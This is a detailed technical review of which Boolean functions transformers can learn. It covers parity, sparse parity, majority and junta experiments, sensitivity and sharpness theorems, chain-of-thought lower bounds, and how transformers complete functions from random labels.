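2. Putting this into the bound on individual strings limits the perturbed network's sensitivity to order n^(1/2 + 6L/d), times √(log n). The condition d > 12L keeps the exponent below 1. For two layers of width 128, the exponent is 0.59.
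3. Two functions with very different average sensitivities must differ on many inputs, because their Fourier weights lie on parities of different sizes.

Let g be the function that the perturbed network computes, and let w be its Fourier coefficient on the parity of all n bits. This term contributes n·w² to the average sensitivity as(g), so w² is at most as(g)/n, which tends to zero. The mean squared difference between parity and g is 1 − 2w plus the mean square of g, so in the limit it is at least 1. A network that outputs 0 on every string has an error of exactly 1, so in the limit the perturbed network predicts parity no better than one that ignores its input.

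The general formula gives a lower bound of only 1/2 for parity, but Hahn and Rofin drop the factor of 2 when outputs are exactly ±1. Their justification works only when the normalized sensitivity is 1. With a lower cut-off between small and large parities, the same proof shows that the result holds for every function. For majority and for a single bit, normalized sensitivity tends to zero, so the theorem puts no lower bound on their sharpness.

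The order of the two limits matters because, at a fixed length, a small enough perturbation has almost no effect on parity or any other function. The theorem instead fixes the perturbation size first and then lengthens the input. However small the perturbation, the network stops computing parity correctly beyond some length, so the curvature of the loss at a parity solution grows without limit as the input lengthens. This also makes length generalization, meaning success on strings longer than those in training, difficult. A network slightly off the exact parity solution will typically fail on long enough strings, even if the exact solution works at every length.

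Theorem 6 is also informative only in the idealized case ε = 0. Standard software uses a positive ε, which caps amplification. This forces the normalized sensitivity of any fixed transformer towards zero, and the bound with it. The case for the theorem's relevance to real networks therefore depends on experiments.

### Sharpness in trained transformers

Hahn and Rofin trained two-layer encoders with width 128 and two heads on four functions: parity, majority, the first bit, and the mean of all bits. For each function, they used every input length from 4 to 30, with ten random initializations per length. To measure sharpness, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the parameters and recorded how much the outputs changed.

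| Function | Limit of the lower bound | Measured rise in sharpness per added bit | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 | 0.050 | 0.88 |
| Majority | 0 | 0.0018 | 0.67 |
| First bit | 0 | 0.000064 | 0.16 |
| Mean of all bits | 0 | −0.000019 | −0.07 |

Parity's sharpness comes close to 1 at about 30 bits, a much shorter length than the constants in the proof suggest. No other function's sharpness rises steeply. Majority's also increases reliably, but 28 times more slowly, which fits its average sensitivity growing like √n. For longer strings, the team could not train comparable networks on parity. For the other three functions, they used networks of width 4, which are too narrow for the theorem to apply, and again only majority's sharpness clearly increased.

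The sharpness figures exclude every run whose final error exceeded 0.001. This makes sense for measuring the surroundings of a solution, since a network that never learned parity has no parity solution to perturb. But it means the figures cannot show how often training fails or whether sharpness caused the failures.

A second experiment tested the trade-off in Corollary 5. The researchers varied the learning rate and the weight decay, a penalty that shrinks parameters during training, to obtain networks with many combinations of parameter size and amplification. Networks with smaller parameters had stronger amplification for all four functions. For parity, the parameter size required for a given amplification also grew with length. It was similar to that of the other functions at 5 bits but larger at 10, 15 and 20 bits. The other functions showed no visible dependence on length.

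Tracking training over time shows the sharp minimum most directly. Averaged over 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, the loss stays high for a while, then suddenly falls to zero as sharpness jumps. Amplification also jumps abruptly, but only slightly. Afterwards, weight decay shrinks the parameters and amplification grows to compensate. Sharpness falls somewhat but levels off well above its values for the less sensitive functions. Without weight decay, sharpness ends lower but is still above those values after 100,000 steps.

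### Writing out the intermediate steps

A transformer can also compute parity one bit at a time, writing down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each new symbol follows from the previous one:

tᵢ = xᵢ XOR tᵢ₋₁

XOR returns 1 when its two inputs differ. Each running parity is the XOR of the previous parity and the next bit, so each step has sensitivity 2 at any input length. A finite automaton is a machine that reads symbols in order and keeps a bounded memory. Hahn and Rofin prove that writing out the states of any such machine also keeps each step's sensitivity bounded. Theorem 6 then implies no minimum sharpness. The lack of a minimum does not prove that the solutions are flat, so Hahn and Rofin also trained an encoder–decoder transformer to write out the running parities. Its sharpness stayed low at lengths of around 300 bits, with no clear increase.

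Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, reach a similar conclusion through upper bounds. They construct a transformer for any function that is a sum of a few small parities, and bound its sharpness at order ωD³, where D is the degree and ω the number of parities. If training finds a solution at least as flat as this construction, with parameters no larger, then its error on new inputs is bounded too. Parity computed in a single pass has degree n, while the running parities used in the step-by-step version have degree 2. The resulting error bound grows exponentially with n for the single pass. They describe the growth as linear for the step-by-step version, though this ignores other terms in the bound that also depend on n. Because both are upper bounds, the comparison shows that the guarantee gets much worse without intermediate steps, but not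 that the error does.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of chain-of-thought steps a hard-attention transformer needs to compute parity must grow in proportion to the input length. The proof extends the 2019 argument. Fixing some input bits makes each internal value depend on only a bounded number of the remaining bits. If there are few steps compared with the input length, fixing a few more bits for each step determines everything the transformer writes, including its answer, while many bits remain free. The answer can't be correct for every setting of those free bits, because flipping any one of them changes the parity.

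They also trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits and had them write only every k-th running parity. This worked up to about k = 3. With k = 3, each step is the parity of four bits (the last written value and three new ones), so its sensitivity is 4. But a larger fixed k would also give bounded sensitivity, so the sharpness theorem cannot explain why success stops near 3. Scratchpads filled with meaningless dots helped much less, even when much longer than the input. Dots also provide extra positions for computation, so the benefit comes mainly from what the transformer writes.

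Large pretrained models show the same contrast. Altabaa and colleagues tested five of them in 2026. None solved parity at 128 bits with reasoning switched off, but GPT-5 solved it with reasoning switched on.

### Parity without layer normalization

Even if a sensitive function needs amplification, a four-layer transformer can compute parity without layer normalization. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) show this in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, and also show that one layer without normalization is not enough.

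Their one-layer result limits average sensitivity to √n times a power of log n. Once the final bit is known, each position's score in a single layer depends only on that position's own bit, so the numerator and denominator of the attention average are both sums with one term per bit. The signs of a fixed number of bounded-degree polynomials then determine the network's decision. Daniel Kane proved in 2014 that the sign of such a polynomial has average sensitivity of at most √n, up to logarithmic factors, and combining a fixed number of signs only multiplies this by a constant. The bound is essentially the best possible, because one layer can compute majority, which has average sensitivity of order √n. Unlike Corollary 5, it holds for parameters and position vectors of any size. Parity therefore requires at least two layers, and the 2022 construction shows that two are enough.

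That construction's position vectors depended on the length of the whole string. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, removed this dependence with three layers, but put no limit on how fast the position vectors grow. The four-layer construction of 2026 bounds their size by a polynomial in the position and needs no layer normalization. It also works when each position can attend only to earlier ones, as in language models.

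Its central idea is to use the number of ones as an address. If a string contains k ones, the network arranges for position k to receive the highest attention score. Each position vector records whether its position is even or odd, so reading position k gives the parity of k. The layers do this as follows:

1. The first layer makes a fixed number of copies of the string and erases most positions in each, so that every copy has few ones relative to its length. The parities of the copies combine into the parity of the original.
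2. For each copy, the second layer computes a number that depends on 1/k.
3. The third layer multiplies the effect of small differences in 1/k by about n¹⁰, using position vectors that contain the tenth power of the position.
4. In the last layer, the score at position k exceeds every other score by at least order n⁶. Attention is then almost entirely on position k, and the network combines the results from all the copies.

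This does not contradict the sharpness theorem. Hahn and Rofin allow the network to change with length only if the constant C, which includes the size of the position vectors, stays bounded. Here the position vectors contain entries of 10²⁰ at position 100, and they keep growing. The proof that one bit's influence shrinks like 1/n also assumes a bounded C, so enormous attention scores can amplify that influence, as layer normalization does elsewhere. Hahn and Rofin had already noted in an appendix that scores growing like n² in a higher layer could turn a faint parity signal into a full one.

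The construction falls outside the theorem's assumptions, but it is not obviously more robust. The score at position i is a quadratic function of 1/i that peaks at 1/k. When k is a fixed share of n, 1/k and 1/(k+1) differ by about 1/n². A relative error of that order in one weight of the last layer therefore moves the peak to a neighbouring position, which has the opposite parity. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that suitable parameters exist but do not claim that training finds them.

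### From a sharp minimum to a rejected rule

Theorem 6 describes the region around a solution, but training may fail long before it reaches that region. For example, Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers on parity with strings of only 8 bits and 65,536 training examples, and accuracy on the training data ranged from 49.7 to 59.1 percent across five runs. The theorem concerns the limit of long inputs, so it cannot explain a failure at 8 bits, particularly since Hahn and Rofin's encoders fitted parity at lengths up to 30. The two set-ups differ in depth, position encoding and the direction of attention. The networks of Altabaa and colleagues attend only to earlier positions, a case the theorem does not cover. Sharpness may contribute to the difficulty of parity on long strings, but it is unlikely to be the only cause.

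The theorem also applies only to networks with a single output. Like the theorem on random transformers by Kövér and colleagues, it does not specify the length at which its bound takes effect.

To explain why a transformer learns one rule over another, we must also assume that training tends to reach flatter minima when several minima fit the data. The standard reason to expect this is that gradient descent with step size η cannot settle in a minimum where the curvature in some direction exceeds 2/η, because it overshoots further with each step. But this only excludes minima above a threshold, which depends on the step size and the optimizer, and does not imply that training reaches the flattest of those that remain. The successful parity runs also show that transformers can settle in quite sharp minima when fitting the data requires it.

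Lintilhac and Shaikh state the premise as an assumption. Their idealized learner minimizes a weighted sum of training error, parameter size and sharpness, and they separately assume that its solution is no larger and no sharper than their hand-built network. In their experiments, trained networks had roughly a hundredth of the hand-built network's sharpness and parameter size. This supports the assumption they need for their error bound, but it is weaker evidence about choosing between rules, because the trained and hand-built networks compute the same function.

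Hahn and Rofin provide one link between sharpness and behaviour on unseen inputs. Their lower bound on sharpness still holds, on average over random training sets, when sharpness is measured only on the training strings, even if no two of those strings are neighbours. A rule that is highly sensitive on the whole input space therefore has a sharp minimum on the training data too, even when its sensitivity can't be determined from the training labels. If training tends to reach flat minima, a transformer should not learn such a rule when a much less sensitive one also fits the data. The results of their experiment with random labels are consistent with this.

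The prediction applies only when the sensitivity of one of the two rules grows in proportion to the input length. For example, it favours majority over parity. The lower bound on sharpness tends to zero for both x₂ and x₁x₂, whose average sensitivities are 1 and 2 at every length, so Theorem 6 would not explain a preference for x₂. The bound also tends to zero for any other rule that depends on a fixed number of bits, including the sparse parities that transformers can learn.

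## Which Boolean functions transformers learn and which they do not

In 2022 Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on full parity and on sparse parity (40,4), with 30,000 random strings of 40 bits for training and 10,000 for validation. They built five datasets for each function, searched widely over depth, width, learning rate and position encoding, and kept the best result. The two architectures had opposite results:

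| Function on 40 bits | Average sensitivity | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 40 | struggles to fit even the training data | learns it under many settings |
| Sparse parity (40,4) | 4 | learns it | fits the training data, near 50% on new strings |

Poor tuning is an unlikely reason for the LSTM's failure. The hyperparameter search took about 400 GPU hours and included runs of more than 100,000 steps. Dropout and weight penalties delayed the overfitting, but stronger regularization kept the LSTM from fitting the training data at all. The contrast depends on input length, though, since both architectures learn both functions on inputs of up to 20 bits.

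### Noise, juntas and the amount of data

The same team flipped between 5 and 20 percent of the training labels at random. Transformers still learned sparse parity without memorizing the wrong labels. They labelled clean test strings perfectly, and their training accuracy settled at the share of correct labels, 80 percent in the noisiest case. After many more steps, some began to memorize the wrong labels too. LSTMs memorized all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and stayed at chance on new strings.

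Transformers also outperformed LSTMs on other sparse functions. A random 5-junta assigns a random label to each of the 32 possible patterns of five chosen bits. On ten such functions over 50 bits, with 10 percent label noise, transformers generalized perfectly every time, while LSTMs stayed below 75 percent accuracy. Without noise, LSTMs learned some 5-juntas on strings shorter than 150 bits. Transformers also learned the majority of five fixed bits in strings of up to 200 bits, and single-bit functions in strings of up to 700, with 10 to 30 percent noise. LSTMs learned both only up to certain lengths. When LSTMs overfitted a sparse function, their sensitivity was much higher than the target's, whereas the transformers' sensitivity matched it.

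Transformers learned sparse parity (40,4) from only 2,500 examples in under 10,000 steps, but with 1,000 examples every run overfitted. Some of the deeper networks overfitted even with 5,000 to 10,000 examples. On small training sets, the network often fits its examples first and only later labels new strings correctly, a delay known as grokking.

Transformers stop succeeding when the string length n and the number of relevant bits k grow large enough. For n = 50 and k = 3, the team tested all the functions and confirmed that transformers learn each of them under 10 percent noise. For n = 100 and k = 5, the team could not get transformers to generalize well.

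Transformers also lost their advantage on strings of varying length. Bhattamishra and colleagues scattered a third symbol, 2, among the zeros and ones, and labeled each string by a sparse parity or sparse majority of what remained after deleting every 2. The relevant bits therefore sat at different places in different inputs, though the sensitivity was still low in an informal sense. Both architectures generalized on short strings (below about 40 symbols for parity and 100 for majority), and neither did on longer ones. Transformers did better only when the lengths hardly varied. The team lists this among the results against its hypothesis.

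They also deny that a bias towards low sensitivity directly explains the success on sparse parity. The two could be related, but a preference for insensitive functions does not identify which four of the 40 bits matter, and finding those bits is the hard part of the task.

### Why the search takes about nᵏ steps

The difficulty of finding the right four bits out of 40 is computational, since very little data is enough to identify them in principle. There are 91,390 possible sets, and each correct label rules out about half of the wrong ones, so about 17 labels carry enough information and a few more make the answer nearly certain.

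A learner that proposes sets and checks their accuracy gets no hint that it is getting closer. Suppose the label is x₁x₂x₃x₄ and the guess is x₁x₂x₃x₅. The guess is right exactly when x₄ = x₅, which holds for half of all strings. A guess with no correct bits is also right half the time. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, use this fact to explain a lower bound for learners that work with averages. It goes back to a model that Michael Kearns introduced in 1998, the statistical query model, and the argument has four steps:

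1. The learner never looks at single examples. It asks for the average of some function of the input and the label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives an answer with an error of up to τ.
2. The target affects the answer only through its correlation with part of the query. Since different parities are uncorrelated, the squares of that part's correlations with all the parities sum to at most 1.
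3. At most 1/τ² parities can therefore have a correlation larger than τ. For every other target, one and the same answer is within the permitted error, so the learner cannot tell those targets apart.
4. T queries can rule out at most T/τ² candidates. To find the right one, T/τ² must be of the same order as the number of candidates, which is nᵏ when k is fixed.

A gradient is an average over examples, so this bound applies to gradient descent with noisy gradients. With B examples per step, the sampling error is about 1/√B. The number of steps times the batch size must then be roughly of order nᵏ, although the formal bound assumes worst-case errors rather than random sampling errors. The bound does not apply to Gaussian elimination, which treats each example as an exact equation and solves the system. Label noise makes that method fail, and computer scientists believe that with noise every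 algorithm needs a number of steps that grows as n raised to a power proportional to k.

Sensitivity does not reflect this cost:

| Sparse parity | Average sensitivity | Normalized sensitivity | Possible sets of bits | Did transformers learn it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (50,3) | 3 | 0.06 | 19,600 | yes |
| (40,4) | 4 | 0.10 | 91,390 | yes |
| (100,5) | 5 | 0.05 | 75,287,520 | no |

The function that transformers failed to learn has the lowest normalized sensitivity of the three. Its average sensitivity is only one higher than that of a function they learned, but it has over 800 times as many candidate sets. With k fixed at 4, increasing the number of bits n from 40 to 400 leaves the average sensitivity at 4 but multiplies n⁴ by 10,000.

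No evidence suggests that transformers do better than this bound. On sparse parity (40,4), more than 75 of 100 runs by Bhattamishra and colleagues succeeded within 20,000 steps of 500 examples each. That is at most 10 million examples, counting repeats, or about four times 40⁴. The bound leaves out constant factors, so the closeness of the two numbers means little.

Full parity is a different kind of problem because there is only one way to choose all n bits, so the learner has nothing to search for. *Learning High-Degree Parities*, from December 2024, studies gradient descent on ordinary neural networks, which learn parities of k bits efficiently when k is constant and fail when both k and n − k grow with n. For full and almost full parity, the outcome depends on the distribution of the initial weights. If each weight is initialized randomly to one of two opposite values, gradient descent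 learns these functions efficiently. Some networks can therefore learn full parity, the most sensitive function, so transformers' trouble with it needs an explanation specific to transformers, such as the sharp minima described in the previous section.

### How gradient descent finds the hidden bits

If every wrong set looks equally bad, it is odd that gradient descent succeeds at all in far fewer than 2ⁿ steps. Barak and colleagues traced the success to a faint signal in the very first gradient. Take a single unit that adds up its n inputs with all weights equal to 1 and outputs the sum if it is positive, otherwise 0. Let the loss be minus the label times the output. For a target parity on the set S, the gradient for weight i is

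−average of (parity of S) · xᵢ · [1 if the sum of the inputs is at least 0, otherwise 0]

Multiplying by xᵢ cancels bit i and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits if i belongs to S, and otherwise gives a parity of k + 1 bits. The last factor equals a constant plus half of majority. Up to sign, the gradient is therefore half of majority's Fourier weight on a parity of size k − 1 for the relevant bits and of size k + 1 for the irrelevant ones. Majority has more weight on each smaller parity than on each larger one, so the relevant bits get the larger gradients.

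For k = 4 and 41 bits, the formula gives gradients of size 0.0016 for relevant bits and 0.00013 for the others. At 101 bits, the values are 0.0004 and 0.00001. The gap between the relevant and irrelevant gradients is 3.8 times smaller at 101 bits, so a learner needs about 14 times as many examples to distinguish it from sampling error, although the target has sensitivity 4 in both cases. In general, the gap is of order n^(−(k−1)/2), and detecting it takes about n^(k−1) examples.

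Label noise that flips 20 percent of the labels multiplies every correlation with the label by 0.6, which a learner can offset with about 2.8 times as many examples. This is consistent with the transformers' robustness in the noise experiments.

*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture with the same exponent, that ordinary fully connected networks of bounded size need at least on the order of n^(k−1) gradient steps on fresh examples. Hints in the training data lower the exponent. If they reveal one of three relevant bits, a parity of two bits remains, and roughly n examples are enough to learn it.

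The training curve does not show a network's early progress. Barak and colleagues demonstrated this by analysing a network that multiplies k weighted sums, each over a separate block of bits that contains one relevant bit. The gradient for each relevant weight is the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights. When all of them equal w, then w grows at the rate w^(k−1), which is slow at first and then explosive if k is at least 3. With many inputs, the error stays above 49 percent for nearly all of training and then drops sharply. Someone who stopped such a run early could not tell from the error whether the network would ever learn.

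The experiments used inputs of 10 to 30 bits and parities of two to four of those bits. For every combination of input length and parity size, each type of network tested, including a simplified transformer, solved the task within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of 25 runs at some learning rate. Random search does not describe the learning well, because it would sometimes find the right set of bits almost immediately, and no run did so in a million repetitions of one experiment. For longer inputs, the number of steps grew faster than the power law fitted to short inputs.

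The proofs cover fully connected networks and plain stochastic gradient descent. Transformers may work differently, since Bhattamishra and colleagues could train them on sparse parity only with Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter. They expect a similar mechanism in transformers but leave its details open, and they do not explain why LSTMs overfit.

### What attention contributes

A transformer may do this search by moving its attention. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Attention Learning is Needed to Efficiently Learn Parity Function*, study a transformer with one attention layer and k heads. Its position vectors place the n positions around a circle. Each head has a trainable direction on that circle and attends most to the positions near it. When the k heads point at the k relevant positions, their average output is the share of ones among the relevant bits. A small feedforward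 network with fixed weights then computes the parity from that share.

This network has 18k + 2 parameters at any input length n. A fully connected network needs a number of parameters proportional to n, because any bit might be relevant and so every bit needs a connection from the start. Attention avoids this by scoring all positions with the same few parameters.

Han and Ghoshdastidar also prove that if training changes only the feedforward part and leaves the attention fixed, then for some choice of the relevant bits the loss stays close to that of guessing, unless the number of heads or the size of the feedforward weights grows with n. In their experiments, trained heads usually gave the relevant bits high attention scores.

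"Efficiently" in the title refers to the number of parameters, not training time. The convergence theorem assumes exact gradients, averaged over all 2ⁿ strings, which removes the sampling error behind the nᵏ scaling. Even so, the progress it guarantees per step shrinks with n as 2^(−(n+1)). Its proof also contains a sign error. Raising the attention score of one position should lower the attention on all the others, but the derivative in the proof implies that it rises. The result on frozen attention does not use that step, and it is more useful here because it shows that the search takes place in the attention weights. How long the search takes for a transformer is still an empirical question.

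Functions much less sensitive than sparse parity can also be hard to learn. *Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions* (2025) studies the AND or OR of a hidden set containing a fixed share of the bits. If training supplies the intermediate results, a single attention head identifies the set in one gradient step. But no polynomial-time learner can train the same model from final answers alone, even with exponentially many examples. An AND of 20 bits has an average sensitivity of about 0.00004 on uniformly random strings because its output is almost always 0. For the same reason, its labels contain very little information about which bits it uses.

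### Nine predictions from sensitivity

In October 2026 Altabaa and colleagues tested sensitivity more broadly by turning Hahn and Rofin's theorem into a rule for classifying tasks. A task is hard if its average sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length, and easy otherwise. They use "easy" as shorthand for "not hard", because the theorem guarantees nothing about functions of low sensitivity. The rule applies to nine of their 19 tasks.

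They then trained a four-layer transformer on each task at string lengths from 8 to 256, with five training-set sizes between 256 and 65,536 examples and five random seeds per size. A task passed if at least one of its 25 runs at length 256 scored 90 percent or more on new strings of that length, on a scale where chance is 0.

| Task | Average sensitivity on uniform bits | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
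| ALL or ANY of the bits | n/2^(n−1) | not hard | learned |
| Majority | of order √n | not hard | learned |
| Parity | n | hard | not learned |
| Retrieve the item at a given position | at most of order log n | not hard | learned |
| ALL or ANY of 2–3 retrieved bits | at most of order log n | not hard | not learned |
| Parity of 2–3 retrieved bits | at most of order log n | not hard | not learned |
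| ALL or ANY of 2–3 fixed bits | at most 3 | not hard | learned |
| Parity of 2–3 fixed bits | 2 or 3 | not hard | learned, rarely on long strings |
| Binary addition | of order n/2ⁿ | not hard | not learned |

Sensitivity correctly predicts the outcome on six of the nine tasks, only one more than predicting "not hard" every time would get. It predicts "hard" only for parity. Predictions based on C-RASP, a small programming language built around counting symbols, are right on eight of the same nine tasks. C-RASP programs translate into transformers, and the language concerns only what transformers can express.

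One of the six correct predictions, the one for ALL, is also weaker than it looks. ALL is almost constant on uniform strings, so the researchers made ones more frequent until both labels were equally common. Half of their strings therefore consist entirely of ones, and flipping any bit of such a string changes the label. The average sensitivity of ALL on these inputs is slightly above n/2, so it grows linearly, as parity's does, yet transformers learn ALL. This does not refute the theorem, which covers only uniform inputs, but the correct prediction depends on measuring sensitivity on strings that rarely appeared in training.

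The three misses all involve more than a fixed set of bits. In the retrieval tasks, the input names the positions to look up, so the relevant bits change from one example to the next. Transformers learned to retrieve a single item at every length. They learned to combine two or three retrieved bits with ALL or ANY only up to lengths between 16 and 64, though more data seemed to help. They did not learn the task when the final step was parity. Retrieval adds little to average sensitivity. When the task is to look up two positions among 256 bits, with the positions written in binary, flipping a single bit can change the output for at most 20 of the 274 bits in any given input.

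The prediction for binary addition uses the sensitivity in the table, which is for checking a proposed sum, but the network was trained to write the sum. Checking has a nearly constant answer because a random proposal is almost always wrong. The prediction would have been the same for writing the sum, because each digit has an average sensitivity below 4 at any length. Flipping either of the two bits in a column always changes that column's digit of the sum, and flipping a bit j columns further down changes it with probability 2⁻ʲ, through the carries. Part of the failure comes from the scoring, which counts an answer as correct only if all n + 1 digits are correct. Accuracy also varied widely between seeds and rose with more data, so Altabaa and colleagues suspect that the difficulty lies in learning addition rather than in what transformers can express.

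The researchers applied the same sensitivity-based predictions to two other tests. When they trained on inputs of up to 32 bits and tested on inputs of up to 256, the predictions were correct on five of six tasks. For pretrained language models with reasoning switched off, the predictions were correct on two of seven, because these models failed at long majority and retrieval tasks that small transformers learn.

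### Rare successes on sparse parity and failure at eight bits

Sparse parity barely passed. The rule required only one successful run, and at each length from 64 bits up, at most one of the 25 runs succeeded. These were parities of two or three bits, whereas the transformers of 2022 had learned parities of four bits among 40. The training budgets help explain the gap. Altabaa and colleagues gave every run 2,048 steps and used a single learning rate for all tasks, while the earlier team tuned the learning rate and allowed up to ten times as many steps, or more. Parity training has a long plateau, so a low success rate after 2,048 steps is weak evidence of what the same network would do after 20,000.

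Similar differences probably explain the most puzzling result, the failure to learn full parity at 8 bits. There are only 256 strings of 8 bits, so the largest training set contains each one about 256 times, and memorizing the answer for each string would have been enough. Yet training accuracy stayed below 60 percent, even though earlier encoders had learned parity on longer strings.

Three differences stand out. The first is again the step limit, which may have ended the runs while they were still on the plateau. Hahn and Rofin followed some of their parity runs for 100,000 steps. The second is the learning rate, which was fixed at 0.001 with no tuning or warm-up. The third is the architecture. In the 2026 network, each position sees only earlier ones, and rotary encoding conveys position only by changing the attention scores according to the distance between two symbols. The earlier encoders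 looked in both directions and added a position vector to each symbol, which makes it easier to treat each bit separately. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unknown how much each contributes.

### Majority is more sensitive than a five-bit parity and easier to learn

Lower average sensitivity does not always make a function easier for transformers to learn. Transformers learned majority on 101 bits, which has an average sensitivity of about 8, from 10,000 examples. They failed to learn the parity of five bits among 100, which has an average sensitivity of 5.

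The Fourier expansion accounts for the difference. For majority on 101 bits, 64 percent of the squared weight is on single bits. Each bit has a correlation of 0.08 with the label, so it agrees with the label on 54 percent of strings. In a sample of 10,000 strings, the standard error of this correlation is 0.01, so the correlations of all 101 bits are clearly distinguishable from zero from the first training step. The network does not have to learn the larger parities separately, because the single-bit part of majority is 0.08 times the sum of the bits, and the sign of that sum is the right answer.

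The five-bit parity has all its Fourier weight on one set of five bits. No parity of fewer than five bits correlates with the label, so a learner cannot build the answer from smaller pieces. Majority has higher average sensitivity because it has weight on many large parities, but these do not make it harder to learn.

The two results come from different set-ups. Kövér and colleagues trained the networks on majority, while Bhattamishra and colleagues tried the parity with different networks and training sets and much more tuning. Altabaa and colleagues found the same pattern within a single set-up. Their transformer learned 256-bit majority, which has an average sensitivity of about 13. It failed on 8-bit parity, which has a sensitivity of 8, and in nearly every run on parities of two or three bits among 64 or more.

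The success on random 5-juntas is also less surprising because these functions usually have some weight on small parities. A random function of five bits has on average 5/32 of its squared weight on single bits, so some of its relevant bits usually correlate directly with the label. A five-bit parity is the worst case among 5-juntas, and ten random draws are very unlikely to include one.

This account works for functions of bits at fixed positions but does not extend to retrieval, which returns the bit at a given address. If the address is in binary, the retrieval function puts only 1/n of its squared weight on single bits, or 0.4 percent at n = 256, yet transformers learned retrieval at every length. In that experiment, however, each address had its own symbol, which attention can match directly to a position, so the expansion in address bits does not describe what the network had to learn.

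## How transformers label unseen inputs when the training labels are random

A network trained on majority or sparse parity can label new strings correctly because one rule generated all the labels, but random labels follow no such rule. The experimenter labels each training string by coin toss, trains the network until it reproduces every label, and then examines how it labels the remaining strings. The training labels carry no information about those strings, so any regularity in the completed function comes from the network and how it was trained.

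### Four ways to complete a three-bit function

Suppose coin tosses gave the label 1 to the strings 110 and 101, and the label 0 to 000, 010, 100 and 011. The strings 001 and 111 have no label, which leaves four consistent rules:

| Label of 001 | Label of 111 | Rule | Average sensitivity | Normalized sensitivity | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃) | 1.25 | 0.42 | 3 |
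| 0 | 0 | x₁ AND (x₂ XOR x₃) | 1.5 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | x₁ if x₂ = 1, otherwise x₃ | 1.5 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | x₁ AND NOT x₃ if x₂ = 1, otherwise x₃ | 1.75 | 0.58 | 3 |

To find the average sensitivities, we count the cube's edges whose ends have different labels. Six of the 12 edges join two labelled strings, and three of those have different labels at their ends. The string 001 has two neighbours labelled 0 and one labelled 1, so labelling it 0 adds one such edge and labelling it 1 adds two. For 111, a 0 adds two and a 1 adds one. The four ways to label these two strings therefore give totals of 5, 6, 6 and 7 edges. We divide each total by 4 to get the average sensitivity, since each edge counts once for each of its two ends and there are eight strings.

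A network with no preference would produce each row in a quarter of its training runs. Its mean sensitivity across runs would be 1.5, or 0.5 after normalization, the same as for a random function. A network that always adopts the least sensitive consistent rule would produce only the first row. A network with a weaker preference for low sensitivity would produce the first row most often and the last row least often.

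A network that chose the row with the lowest degree would always produce the third row. Its sensitivity would be exactly 1.5, so an experimenter who measured only sensitivity would see no bias at all. (If outputs may be any real number, the min-degree interpolator still gives 111 the label 1, but its output on 001 lies exactly halfway between the two labels.)

A mean below 1.5 shows that the four rows are not equally likely, but not that the network produces the first row in most runs. If the rows appeared in 40, 25, 25 and 10 percent of runs, the mean would be 1.425, yet the network would adopt the least sensitive rule less than half the time.

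### A thousand random labels on 40-bit strings

In 2022, Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of similar size on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels. They used 20 such datasets and 100 runs for each architecture. Each run started from Xavier weights with zero biases and continued until the training error was zero. After every pass through the data, they estimated the sensitivity of the function the network computed.

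Sensitivity rose gradually in both architectures, but it ended much lower in the transformers than in the LSTMs. In a separate comparison of final sensitivity, with 100 networks trained on each of 15 datasets, the transformers were again consistently lower.

The training labels put almost no constraint on these sensitivity values. The 1,000 strings are about one in a billion of all 40-bit strings, and the chance that at least one pair of them differs in exactly one bit is about 1 in 55,000. A network could memorize the 1,000 labels and output 0 everywhere else, which would give a normalized sensitivity below one in a billion. It could also memorize them and compute parity everywhere else, which would give a value of almost 1.

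Transformers evidently don't adopt the least sensitive consistent rule here. That rule roughly amounts to outputting a constant except on the memorized strings, and its estimated sensitivity would be zero, whereas the transformers' sensitivity rose as they fitted the labels. A network might avoid the constant rule because flipping any one of the 40 bits in each of its roughly 500 exceptions changes the output, which gives the rule the highest possible maximum sensitivity even though its average is extremely low.

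Comparing the transformers with a random function, whose normalized sensitivity is 1/2, is not very informative either, because most smooth ways of filling in the unseen labels would score well below 1/2. One example is a rule that adds up the single bits and all the two-bit parities, each with its own weight, and outputs the sign of the sum. It has 821 weights, including a constant, which is typically enough to fit 1,000 random labels. Flipping one bit reverses the sign of about one in 20 terms. If the weights are random, the sums before and after the flip therefore have a correlation of about 0.9, and two quantities with that correlation have different signs about 14 percent of the time. The rule's normalized sensitivity is then about 0.14, although nobody designed it to be insensitive.

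The comparison with LSTMs is better evidence. Both architectures fitted the same kind of data perfectly, so the difference must come from the architectures and how training acts on them. But this compares two kinds of network, not two rules. Transformers could tend more towards low sensitivity than LSTMs do and still often learn the more sensitive of two particular rules. Some of the difference might also come from networks that give most strings the same label, which keeps their sensitivity low.

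In 2026 Kövér and colleagues trained transformers with randomly sampled hyperparameters on ten times as many random labels, again using 40-bit strings. Some configurations could not fit the labels, and the average sensitivities of those networks clustered around 0. Low sensitivity after training can therefore mean that a network failed to fit its training data. Pooling such networks with successful ones would overstate the bias toward low sensitivity. Bhattamishra and colleagues avoided this by requiring zero training error.

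### Completing ten-bit functions

In 2024 Hahn and Rofin drew ten random functions of ten bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 labelled strings, with ten different training sets for each function and training-set size. There are only 1,024 ten-bit strings, so they had each trained network label all of them, which gives the network's whole function exactly.

The functions that the transformers completed had lower average sensitivity than the random functions that supplied the training labels. The gap was larger when the training set was smaller. Hahn and Rofin explain that a smaller training set constrains the function less, so the network's own tendency toward low sensitivity has more effect.

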